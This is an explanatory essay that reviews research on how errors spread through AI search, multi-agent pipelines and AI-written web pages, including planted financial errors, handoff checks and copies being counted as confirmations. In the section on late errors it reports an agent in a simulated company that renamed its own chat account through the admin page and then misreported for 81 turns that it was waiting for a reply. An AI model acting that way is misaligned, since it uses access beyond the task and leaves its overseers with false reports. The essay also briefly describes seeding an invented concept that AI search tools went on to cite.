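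They attribute the gain to people going to Reddit for other people's experiences. An Overview can name the capital of France, but someone who wants to know what it is like to live in Paris may prefer to read the whole discussion. Communities built on opinions, advice and experience did gain 2.3 times as many comments as those built on facts.

But the fact-based communities also gained almost eight comments a day, so the type of content can't be the whole explanation. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) supports this, since chatbots should replace requests for information most easily. That study also checked 223,775 comments for machine-written text and found no greater rise in informational communities than in the others. Burtch and colleagues think Reddit's stronger social ties prevented a decline.

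Google's treatment of Reddit probably matters as well. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that Reddit isn't usually among the top ordinary results for many searches, but AI Overviews cite it very often, after a data-sharing agreement between Google and Reddit. An Overview can therefore introduce Reddit to people who would otherwise have missed it. Wikipedia already ranked near the top, so a citation could bring it fewer new visitors, and it risked losing more visits when the answer appeared above its link. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that Wikipedia lost about 5 percent of its search visits.

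Reddit's advantage may not last. Google's AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions, launched worldwide in August 2025. Over the next four months, the gain in experience-based communities shrank from about 17 comments a day to fewer than five, roughly the same as in fact-based ones. By these estimates, both still got more comments than they would have without AI search, but people seem to have asked Google many of their follow-up questions instead.

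More comments don't necessarily mean more corrections. Zhang and colleagues counted comments without judging their quality, and a new comment might fix a mistake, repeat it or make a joke. Even when a comment corrects a post, the post itself usually stays wrong. Someone who opens the discussion can read both, but someone who reads an AI summary sees the correction only if the model includes it.

### Errors that nobody corrects

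Wikipedia would be a good place to find out whether errors now last longer. It keeps old versions of its articles, so a researcher can date the edits that introduced and removed a false statement. Kumar and colleagues did something similar for hoaxes, years before AI answers. A new study could compare articles that lost many of their search visitors with similar articles that lost few.

A study of this effect would also have to record who made each correction, because regular editors may keep fixing obvious errors quickly even as traffic falls. The errors to watch are those that passing readers used to fix, such as a wrong opening year for a bridge.

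## What happens to an error passed from agent to agent

When one AI agent passes a false statement to another, the second agent may repeat it, build on it, leave it out or correct it. The outcome depends largely on whether any later agent can see the original source. In one pipeline where later agents saw only each other's text, 61 percent of planted false figures reached the final report. When agents also had the original question or the correct facts, they disputed or corrected many errors, but they sometimes dropped true statements.

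### Corruption and repair

Suppose a report contains many separate claims and passes through a series of agents. At each step, an agent turns a correct claim into a wrong one with probability *e* and repairs a wrong one with probability *r*. If a share *w* of the claims is wrong before a step, the share afterwards is

*w*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *w*)*e*

The left-hand term is the wrong claims that the agent fails to repair, and the right-hand term is the correct claims that it spoils. If every claim starts out correct, the share wrong after *n* steps is

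*e*/(*e* + *r*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *r*)^*n*]

In a long chain, the share of wrong claims settles at *e*/(*e* + *r*), the point at which each agent spoils as many claims as it repairs. In the table, *e* is 2 percent.

| Steps | No repair | *r* = 2% | *r* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% wrong | 8% | 7% |
| 20 | 33% | 28% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% | 17% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% | 17% |

Repair makes little difference over four steps because there are few errors to repair yet. Over 20 steps, a 10 percent chance of repair cuts the share of wrong claims by more than half. Incidental human reading was one source of *r*, as when the analyst corrected her colleague's Boeing figure between two steps. When agents pass text to each other and nobody reads it, *r* depends only on the agents and any planned checks.

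*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) suggests that 2 percent is a reasonable order of magnitude for *e*. It tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including crystallography and music notation. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had corrupted 25 percent of the documents' content on average, and the other models did worse. A constant rate of about 1.4 percent per interaction, with no repair, would cause the same loss, but the actual damage was less regular because the models made rare but severe errors. Letting them use software tools didn't help.

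The formula also assumes that an old error is as easy to repair as a new one. Suppose instead that an agent can repair an error only at the next step, again with a 10 percent chance. About 31 percent of claims would then be wrong after 20 steps, nearly as many as with no repair. The share of wrong claims therefore depends heavily on whether errors become harder to find as they move along a chain.

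### A false figure in four texts

Singh and Pawar tested this with their pipeline of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents, in which each agent sees only the text from the one before. They used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of expert-answered questions about company filings. After the researcher agent wrote its notes, a program altered two or three numbers in them for each question, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

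Two detectors then looked for the planted errors in each agent's text. One was the AI model GPT-4o, which audited the text without seeing the filings or the reference answers. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers with the reference answers, the evidence behind them and the researcher agent's original notes.

| Text written by | GPT-4o found | Number matcher found | Either found |
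|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors' performance dropped most when the analyst agent turned the researcher's figures into calculations. In the pipeline's Boeing example, anyone with the filing can see that the researcher's $71.2 billion should be $63.1 billion. To check the analyst's "8.3 percent rise," they have to find two years of costs and redo the division. The writer's "significant cost headwinds" doesn't correspond to any line in the filing.

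The Boeing case is probably an illustration rather than one of the 346 planted errors, because the false figure is only 12.8 percent too high and the program changed dollar amounts by at least 15 percent. Smaller errors are presumably harder to notice. Even among the planted errors, an auditor model without the sources did worse on dollar amounts than on percentages. The best model Singh and Pawar tried, Qwen3.5-397B, found 98 percent of the false percentages in the researcher's notes and 86 percent of the false dollar amounts. A profit margin that jumps by ten points looks odd, but a large company's costs could plausibly be 15 percent higher.

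A handoff can also hide an agent's doubt about its answer. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that has several plausible answers but must pass on one, because the next agent expects a single query, plan or field value. If the researcher agent was unsure which of two columns in Boeing's results to use, the analyst agent can't tell that from a note that reads "total costs, $71.2 billion". It therefore has no reason to check that number before any other. A person with the same doubt might have added a question mark to the note.

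### Errors that drop out of the text

A detector can also miss an error because the error is no longer there. The writer agent was limited to 300 to 500 words, so it couldn't include every figure. In a separate run with no checks, this time with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agents' model, the planted number was still present in 92.2 percent of cases after the analyst, 65.9 percent after the writer and 60.7 percent in the final report.

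Singh and Pawar say that 82 errors, or 23.7 percent, survived undetected in the final text of the first experiment, because neither detector found them there. Some of those errors had probably dropped out of the text. But the survival figures could also be too low. Singh and Pawar seem to count an error as surviving only if the planted number is still in the text, so they would miss the error in a report that omits the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3 percent rise.

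### Checks at every handoff

Singh and Pawar then added boundary gates, which are automatic checks that run at the handoffs before the next agent starts work. Each gate compared the numbers in the text with reference values. If a number was wrong, the gate marked it and gave the next agent the value to use instead. For comparison, they also ran the pipeline with a single check after the last agent.

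| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Rated quality, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates added less than a second to each run and raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions. They were better at removing false numbers than at restoring true ones. In 87 of the 266 cases, the next agent dropped the false number but didn't use the right one, leaving a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for most of the fall in rated quality. The rating measured only a report's internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score well.

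The comparison with the end check is of limited use because the end check could flag errors but not correct them, and no later agent could act on the flags. Any error it found therefore stayed in the report, so it is not surprising that 58.4 percent is so close to 60.7. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether anyone checks at all, but their experiment changed the timing and the power to correct together. A fairer test would let the end check send the report back for correction. Such a check might have removed many of the planted errors, since the number matcher in the first experiment still found 67.1 percent of them in the final text.

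The gates also had the correct answers to check against. A real pipeline would at best have the company's filing, which contains many other numbers. Most of the failing claims that Zhu and colleagues examined used a correct number in the wrong place. A gate that checked only whether $70.1 billion appears in Boeing's results would accept it as the cost for 2022, even though it is the cost for 2023. To catch the mistake, the gate would have to check the column headings.

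The design also made the reviewer's job harder by giving it nothing to check the work against. A human editor could usually open the filing, and so could a reviewer agent if its developer allowed it. The low detection rate at the end shows what happens when an organization adds a reviewer without that access. This arrangement may be common, but agent pipelines can avoid it. The models in the pipeline, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also small and far behind the best available by the end of 2026.

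### Why three gates did little more than one

The gate after the researcher agent flagged 75.4 percent of the planted errors, the gate after the analyst 51.7 percent and the gate after the writer 10.7 percent. Singh and Pawar treat the remainders as the chances that an error escapes each gate and multiply them:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6 percent

They compare this predicted share with the 16.2 percent of errors that survived to the final report, and attribute the difference to rounding and changes of format. The more direct comparison is with the 23.1 percent of errors that passed all three gates, which is more than twice the predicted share. At least one gate flagged the other 76.9 percent. Fewer errors survived to the final report than passed the gates, presumably because some dropped out of the text without being flagged.

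The gates did not miss errors independently, so multiplying their miss rates underestimates how many errors passed all three. The researcher's gate missed 85 of the 346 errors. At their overall catch rates, the later gates would have caught about 48 of those 85, but they caught only five. All three gates ran the same test, so an error in a form the test couldn't match, such as an unusual unit, was likely to pass each time. A person glancing at the text might not have been more reliable overall, but would probably have missed different errors.

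The last gate's 10.7 percent understates how well it caught errors in prose, because only 24.6 percent of the planted numbers were still in the text when it ran. It flagged about 43 percent of the errors it could have found (10.7 / 24.6). The same calculation gives 78 percent for the researcher's gate and 74 percent for the analyst's. Errors did become harder to catch, but the detection rate fell much less than the drop from 75 to 11 percent implies.

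The practical advice still mostly holds. One check straight after the researcher agent caught nearly everything that three checks caught, and did so while the errors were still plain numbers. But the multiplied rates are a poor guide to longer pipelines. Singh and Pawar use them to predict that, with gates, 8 to 12 percent of errors would survive a pipeline of six agents. If extra gates keep missing the same errors, more could easily survive.

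### Chains in which agents improve the answer

Other experiments give later agents more information. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), every agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. The study ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The models made the errors themselves. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

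The study also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The next agent repeated the error | 21.3% |
| The next agent made the error milder | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| The next agent made the error worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
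| The next agent changed its meaning | 1.6% |

If 35 percent were a fair estimate of *r* and *e* were still 2 percent, only about 5 percent of claims would be wrong in the long run, a much smaller share than in Singh and Pawar's chain.

But the improvement from 0.422 to 0.272 could simply mean that LLaMA-3-70B gets lower scores on this measure than GPT-5.3 does, whatever the earlier agents wrote. The three agents ran on different models, and each model's average exactly matches the average for one position in the chain. GPT-5.3's overall score equals the average for first agents, and LLaMA's equals the average for third agents. GPT-5.3 must therefore have started every chain in the main experiment, and LLaMA must have finished every three-agent chain.

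Jamshidi and colleagues also varied the order of the models, which helps separate the two explanations. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when GPT-5.3 went first. Seeing other agents' answers seems to have lowered GPT-5.3's score by about a fifth. This is evidence that agents can repair each other's errors, but the drop is smaller than the fall of more than a third in the main result.

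The repairs also lowered factual accuracy, from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents, and an answer can get a better hallucination score by saying less. A single agent with retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score than the full chain (0.352) but higher factual accuracy (0.815). The paper also describes runs with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but gives no results for them, so it doesn't show whether the improvement continues in longer chains or whether agents correct planted errors.

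### Repeating an error and reporting it

Some apparent evidence that errors spread between agents comes from the way researchers count them. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier conclusion because the judging model had counted agents' reports of a teammate's error as errors themselves. In the main experiment, three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named a wrong destination that contradicted the task. When every agent could read the others' full output, the share of facts that the judge marked as wrong rose from 28.9 to 55.4 percent, which looked like contamination.

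The judge had counted any mention of a wrong value. A planner that wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" would have been marked down for mentioning Lisbon, although it had found the error. Rodrigues had three other models recheck the saved texts, separating what an agent asserted from what it only reported. The increase disappeared when only asserted wrong values were counted. Sharing everything then lowered the rate by 2.1 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. None of the 50 texts by the planner and the travel adviser that could have picked up the wrong destination asserted it. Forty-nine attributed it to another agent or source, and the other gave the right destination.

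These agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. With the older Llama 3.3 70B, two of 40 texts asserted the wrong destination, and some later tests with Claude models as judges showed a small increase. No human has yet checked the labels. The conditions also favored the agents, because the prompt told them to flag discrepancies and the task gave them the correct destination for comparison. Singh and Pawar's analyst agent had nothing to compare the $71.2 billion with.

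Singh and Pawar's counts may have a similar flaw. Their first gate flagged 75.4 percent of the errors, but 70.2 percent of the planted numbers still appeared in the analyst's text. An analyst that wrote "the earlier figure of $71.2 billion was wrong" would presumably have counted as passing the error on. If so, the counts understate how well the gates worked at that stage.

Reporting an error doesn't repair it. If a travel-planning agent finds both Lisbon and Barcelona listed as the destination, it should point out the conflict, but someone still has to decide which city to book. The warning may be lost if the next agent's form has room for only one destination.

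### When every agent has the same wrong text

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared an error that reaches one agent with an error that reaches all of them. They tested six ways of organizing the agents, including a simple sequence, a debate and a vote, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ran each arrangement on three Qwen models, two from the newer Qwen3.5 series.

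When the researchers put a factual error into the input that all the agents shared, average accuracy across the six arrangements fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they put it into a single agent's input, accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points. Other agents still had the correct text and either outvoted or ignored the mistaken one.

Using a stronger model did not protect against a shared error. The largest of the three, with 122 billion parameters, gave the most correct answers on clean input, but a shared error still lowered its score by 21 to 33 points, depending on how the agents were arranged. This is understandable, since a model that reasons well from correct text will also reason well from wrong text. The arrangement of the agents mattered at least as much as the model. With the oldest model, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent in a mesh of interconnected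 agents, but only from 34 to 28 percent in a system with a feedback loop.

These results help reconcile the other experiments. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the later agents had no evidence except the researcher's notes, so an error in the notes was effectively a shared error even though only one agent had received it. In the travel experiment, two agents had the right destination in their own instructions, so the booking agent's error remained local. The number of agents matters less than how many of them have separate access to the facts. Similarly, four people who read the same wrong slide are no better protected than a single reader, unless one of them happens to open Boeing's results.

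Giving just one agent that access may provide much of the benefit. In a further test without planted errors, Yu and colleagues supplied retrieved documents to a single agent, which they chose by measuring where the system's performance was weakest. Accuracy was on average 19 points higher than without retrieval, and the system used 16 percent more computation. With the two newer models, this worked about as well as supplying documents to every agent and used little more than half the computation.

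They also tried to predict how far an error would spread. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then chained these measurements in the order the agents worked. The predictions ranked the setups well, with a correlation of about 0.84 between predicted and actual effects, but were less reliable about the size of each effect. A developer could use such a model to find the handoff that most needs a check, but shouldn't rely on it to estimate how many errors will remain.

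### What "17 times" measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) give a much larger figure in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with the same computing budget for each arrangement. They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with a central coordinator.

The 17.2 is a "trace-level" estimate of how much extra work the agents do because of coordination failures, based on the amount of text in their logs. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. A separate "task-level" figure is the share of tasks that a group of agents fails divided by the share that a single agent fails. The table gives this ratio, calculated from the average success rates in the paper.

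| Arrangement | Trace-level figure | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Coordinator plus debate | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

Independent agents therefore failed 18 percent more often than a single agent, while the other three arrangements failed about as often as one. Kim and colleagues put the task-level figure at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than these averages imply but far below 17.

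The 17.2 figure is also an odd measure of errors passing between agents, because the independent agents never read each other's work. A final step joins their answers without comparing them. The paper's breakdown of errors shows zero coordination failures for this arrangement. In a statistical model of success that also included features such as efficiency and the number of tools, amplification had no significant effect of its own.

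When a coordinator or other agents compared answers before combining them, factual errors fell by 22.7 percent on average, and by 31.4 percent on financial tasks, whose numerical answers are easier to compare. Independent agents made 4.6 percent more factual errors than a single agent. In the corruption and repair model, agents that read each other's work somewhat increase *r*.

Agents that use their budget on messages have less left for the work, which is why fewer factual errors didn't lead to more completed tasks overall. On financial analysis, where several agents could research different parts of the question, a central coordinator raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent. But on a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, a coordinator lowered it from 57 to 28 percent. One agent looked up a recipe that any of them could have found instantly,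 and another checked an inventory that they could all see.

These results come from models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed. The paper's evidence suggests that extra agents help less once a single agent already succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. So as models improve, developers may have less reason to split a job among agents, which would mean fewer handoffs where information can be lost. But many handoffs will remain, because agents from different companies will still have to deal with each other.

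### How late errors come to light

In a released run from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It opened the company chat's administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner." It then sent the question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. A person reading the chat for another reason could have seen that the message had gone to the wrong colleague.

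*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses this run as an example of how far a mistake can lie from its visible effect. In the 95 failed runs the study analyzed, the original mistake typically came 18 percent of the way through, and the failure typically became visible a further two thirds of the run later. An AI model made these judgments, but they broadly agreed with human labels. In 37 of the 88 runs that could be compared, the model placed the origin earlier than the step people had marked as decisive.

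An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 31 percent of the failed runs, but no response removed the error. Any sample of failures would contain few successful repairs, but the study shows why late repair is difficult. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again. Some mistakes also have effects outside the agents' text. Correcting the false belief that Alex Turner had received the message would not have changed the account's name back.

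## When AI systems retrieve pages written by AI

An AI agent's mistake can also spread through the open web. Someone publishes the agent's output as a web page, a search engine indexes it, and another AI system retrieves the page and cites it as evidence. This process is slower than a handoff between agents and gives people more chances to notice the mistake. In one experiment, AI-written articles came to fill about four fifths of the top search results without making answers less accurate. But those articles added no new evidence, and when pages all derive from one output, their agreement is little evidence that the output is right.

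### One wrong figure on four pages

Suppose the agents' report on Boeing, with its wrong cost of $70.1 billion for 2022, is posted on an investment blog whose owner never opened Boeing's results. The owners of three other sites ask a chatbot for an article about Boeing's finances. The chatbot retrieves the blog post, and each site publishes the figure in different words. Most people who check AI answers run a new search, and an analyst who doubts the figure and does the same will find four pages that give it. An AI search tool could cite all four, and its answer would score well on claim fidelity because every cited page supports it.

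Suppose that pages like these are right four times out of five and that the analyst starts out undecided. One page should make her 80 percent confident. If four authors had each looked up the figure separately, each page would multiply the odds by four, giving 256 to 1, or 99.6 percent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states the general rule that votes add up this way only if they are independent given the truth. Here three of the pages repeat the blog, so she should still be 80 percent confident, and treating the four pages as separate confirmations would be false corroboration.

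Something similar can happen with Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's articles often come almost entirely from Wikipedia. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that ChatGPT and Claude have drawn on Grokipedia in their answers. An answer that cites both encyclopedias may therefore have only one independent source. If a reader corrects an error in the Wikipedia article, the error may remain in Grokipedia's copy.

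AI search tools can quickly repeat newly published material. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that these tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week. The tools didn't pick up most of the other topics the researchers tried, so publishing something doesn't guarantee that an AI system will repeat it.

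Bandara and colleagues call the loop "epistemic recursion" and expect it to detach knowledge on the web from "human ground truth" over time. In their paper, they propose redesigning the web but don't measure whether this happens.

### How the loop differs from model collapse

People often confuse this loop with model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. They trained language models on text that earlier models had generated, and the output became less varied until it no longer resembled the original data. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a die. Someone rolls it ten times and gets no 2s, which happens about one time in six. If she then reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again.

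Researchers still disagree about how much this threatens real models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models degrade when generated data replace the original data in each generation, but not when generated data accumulate alongside the original data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a later theoretical result in which collapse persists even when original and generated data are mixed.

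When the pages a model retrieves change, its answers can change without retraining. A wrong page can therefore affect answers as soon as a search engine indexes it, and the answers can recover as soon as somebody corrects the page. If a model learned the error in training, correcting the page doesn't immediately fix its answers. A single page can also matter more in retrieval, because an answer may draw on ten pages while a training set covers much of the internet.

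### How many of the cited pages AI wrote

AI-written text is now common on the web, though more so on some kinds of sites than others. In a July 2026 snapshot, Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the pages that had appeared since ChatGPT's release. In samples from 2026, the signs appeared on about 10 percent of .com pages, 4.6 percent of .org pages, and about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. These lower figures seem to include older pages.

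Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI search tools cite AI-written pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 2,848 responses cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could collect the text of 19,154. A detector called Pangram classified about 16 percent of those as AI-written.

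The true share is probably higher. Pangram flagged none of 200 texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, but it also did not flag 31.4 percent of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23 percent (16 ÷ 0.686). That correction would be too large if people wrote some of the 105 articles, which the researchers couldn't rule out.

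Copilot cited AI-written pages at the highest rate, 27.8 percent, followed by Gemini (14.7 percent), Perplexity (9.4 percent) and ChatGPT (7.3 percent). ChatGPT's figure looks too low because it is 765 AI-written pages divided by all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't collect. If they collected text from 73 percent of its pages, as in the sample as a whole, the rate would be about 10 percent.

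The audit didn't test whether the AI-written pages were accurate. Some were in the US National Institutes of Health's archive of research papers, where a scientist may have used AI only to polish the English. Another 28 were on factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and concedes that "Accuracy is hard." When a search tool cites a factually.co page, it is using another AI system's answer as evidence.

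Druck and Smith report much higher figures for ChatGPT, at 38.9 percent of references in January 2026 and 42.7 percent in June. They used a different detector and counted pages that mixed human and AI writing. The choice of questions probably matters too, since most of theirs asked for the best product, business or place of some kind, and marketers write many pages to influence those answers. The June figure for their other questions was 27.5 percent.

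Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* that Google's AI Overviews cite AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for search rank.

However, Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that government health sites, research sites and regulators have climbed the list of sites ChatGPT cites most in the United States, while explainer sites have fallen. An answer taken directly from a regulator's page has had fewer chances to pick up someone else's mistake.

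### When AI articles crowd out their own sources

AI-written articles can rank above the pages they were based on. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the South Korean search company Naver, call this retrieval collapse in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and used Google to collect ten web pages for each. A small model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote 20 articles per question, each based on a random selection of the ten pages, much as a content farm might.

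The researchers added these articles to the original pages one at a time, until AI had written 20 of the 30 pages. At each stage, a ranker picked the top ten pages and a model answered the question from them. They tried an AI ranker and BM25, a standard keyword ranker that scores pages by the words they share with the question.

| AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten, keyword ranker | AI share of top ten, AI ranker | Correct answers, keyword ranker | Correct answers, AI ranker |
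|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Both rankers favored the AI articles, which would have filled only 67 percent of the top ten at the end if pages had been chosen at random. Yu, Kim and Kim overstate the result when they write that "nearly all retrieved evidence is synthetic," because about two of the ten pages were still originals.

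The steady accuracy is good evidence against the simple worry that AI-written pages make answers worse. The AI articles were right 67 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the original pages. On average, someone who just wanted an answer would have lost nothing.

But accuracy doesn't measure how many independent sources an answer has. The model either took what it wrote in the 20 articles from the ten pages or made it up. Suppose one original page gives the wrong year for an event and another gives the right one. If both are in the top ten, the answering model at least has both years available. If articles based on the wrong page displace the right one, the conflict disappears and the wrong answer gains several citations. On another question, articles based on the right page might displace the wrong one, so average accuracy could stay near 68 percent while individual answers became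 harder to check.

The experiment also covers only one generation of AI articles. GPT-5-nano always wrote from the original pages, so errors could not build up over generations. The paper also gives no score for the answering model without any pages. Some of the stability may come from questions the model could already answer from memory.

### Misleading pages

Yu, Kim and Kim repeated the experiment with deliberately misleading articles. This time the model wrote clickbait without seeing the original pages, then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. Under the keyword ranker, these articles filled 24 percent of the top ten when they made up half of the pool, and 19 percent when they made up 67 percent. The AI ranker kept them below 0.1 percent throughout.

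Even under the keyword ranker, the misleading articles received no more than 0.5 percent of the citations. On 1,000 questions, accuracy fell from 68.2 to 65.6 percent, a drop small enough that it could be partly chance.

The AI ranker probably wasn't recognizing falsehoods, though, because it also shut out the misleading articles that still contained the right answer, about 38 percent of them. More likely, it ranked the articles low because they were written without source material and so were vaguer or less relevant. A harder test would change one number in a good page, producing an error like the wrong Boeing figure. Nothing in the experiment suggests that either ranker would detect such an error.

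### When a model retrieves its own answers

Druck and Smith ran the loop for up to 30 rounds. They work for Graphite, which advises businesses on how to show up in AI search and so has a commercial interest in the subject, as Axios notes in *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*.

In each round of their simulations, Druck and Smith gave a model some web pages about a question and had it write ten answers. The model then expanded one of its answers into an article, which replaced one of the pages in the next round. In other versions, new articles replaced all the pages at once, or joined the original pages in a pool that the system searched. Druck and Smith counted answers to list questions as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same things, and answers to advice questions as collapsed when they were paraphrases of each other. Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 ended in collapse. Answers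 didn't collapse in control runs where the model added no articles of its own.

One of the questions was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" At first, all ten of GPT-5.2's answers included Kai Cenat, five included xQc and two included Squeezie. After five rounds, each streamer was in either every answer or none. xQc was in all of them, while Ninja, who had appeared often at the start, was in none. When Druck and Smith ran the same question nine times, different streamers remained each time, so the result depended largely on chance.

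The answers that converged in the simulations were lists and opinions. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because the answers to those should agree anyway, and Axios makes the same point using the question of who won the Super Bowl. The simulations therefore show how an arbitrary selection can come to look like a consensus, but they don't show that errors spread this way. A reader who asked the question again, or opened the pages behind the answer, would keep finding the same names.

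When the researchers replaced one article, the share of list questions with identical answers rose from 3 to 23 percent. When they replaced every page, it rose only to 29 percent.

One reason is that the models cited their own articles so often. GPT-5.2 Chat cited 39 percent of the articles it had written, 9 percent of the original pages that other AI had probably written and 7 percent of the human-written ones. Its own articles had an advantage because they answered the exact question. But even among pages with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, it cited 38 percent of its own and 13 percent of the others. Druck and Smith suspect that the model favors either its own conclusions or its own style, but they can't tell which from their data. AI writing alone doesn't seem to make the answers identical, since about 40 percent of the original pages for these questions were already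 AI-written and only 3 percent of the questions had identical answers at the start.

The simulated loop is much tighter than the real one because the same model wrote and read the articles, each article answered exactly the question the researchers would ask next, and nobody else published anything. Druck and Smith haven't tested whether a model also favors articles written by another company's model. They acknowledge that their simulations don't prove that real AI search is collapsing. OpenAI told Axios that it is "constantly refining" its search indexing, ranking and model behavior.

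### Copies and confirmations

An AI system that retrieves the four Boeing pages would do no harm by reading all of them if it gave them the weight of one. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for what such sources are worth. If the errors of *k* sources follow a normal distribution with the same variance, and any two have correlation *ρ*, the sources are worth

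*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. Four independent pages (*ρ* = 0) count as four, and four exact copies (*ρ* = 1) count as one. With a correlation of 0.5, four pages are worth 1.6. Adding more pages helps less and less, because the total can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which in this case is two.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether language models make this allowance. It used 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the reports, and attributed the reports to invented news outlets. The table shows the share of false claims that each model accepted as true.

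| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smallest models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies much like confirmations, and a note saying that the reports shared a source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every copied claim when told that the reports shared a source. It accepted every claim that came in three different wordings when it had no such note, and still accepted 36 percent of them when a note described the reports as rewrites of one story.

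The models could answer only true or false, which may have led them to accept claims they would otherwise have marked "unsure." But when phi4 was given that third option, its acceptance rate still rose from 33 percent with one report to 96 percent with three copies.

Paraphrases matter most for the loop, because a chatbot asked for an article will normally reword its sources. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested their effect by asking models disputed questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and then giving them documents that contradicted their initial answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer in 76 percent of cases when the documents were paraphrases of a single text, and in 64 percent when they were distinct. The three other models also changed their answers more often when given paraphrases. But a single paraphrase wasn't more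 persuasive than a single distinct document. When Gemini changed its answer, it took an average of 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.4 distinct documents.

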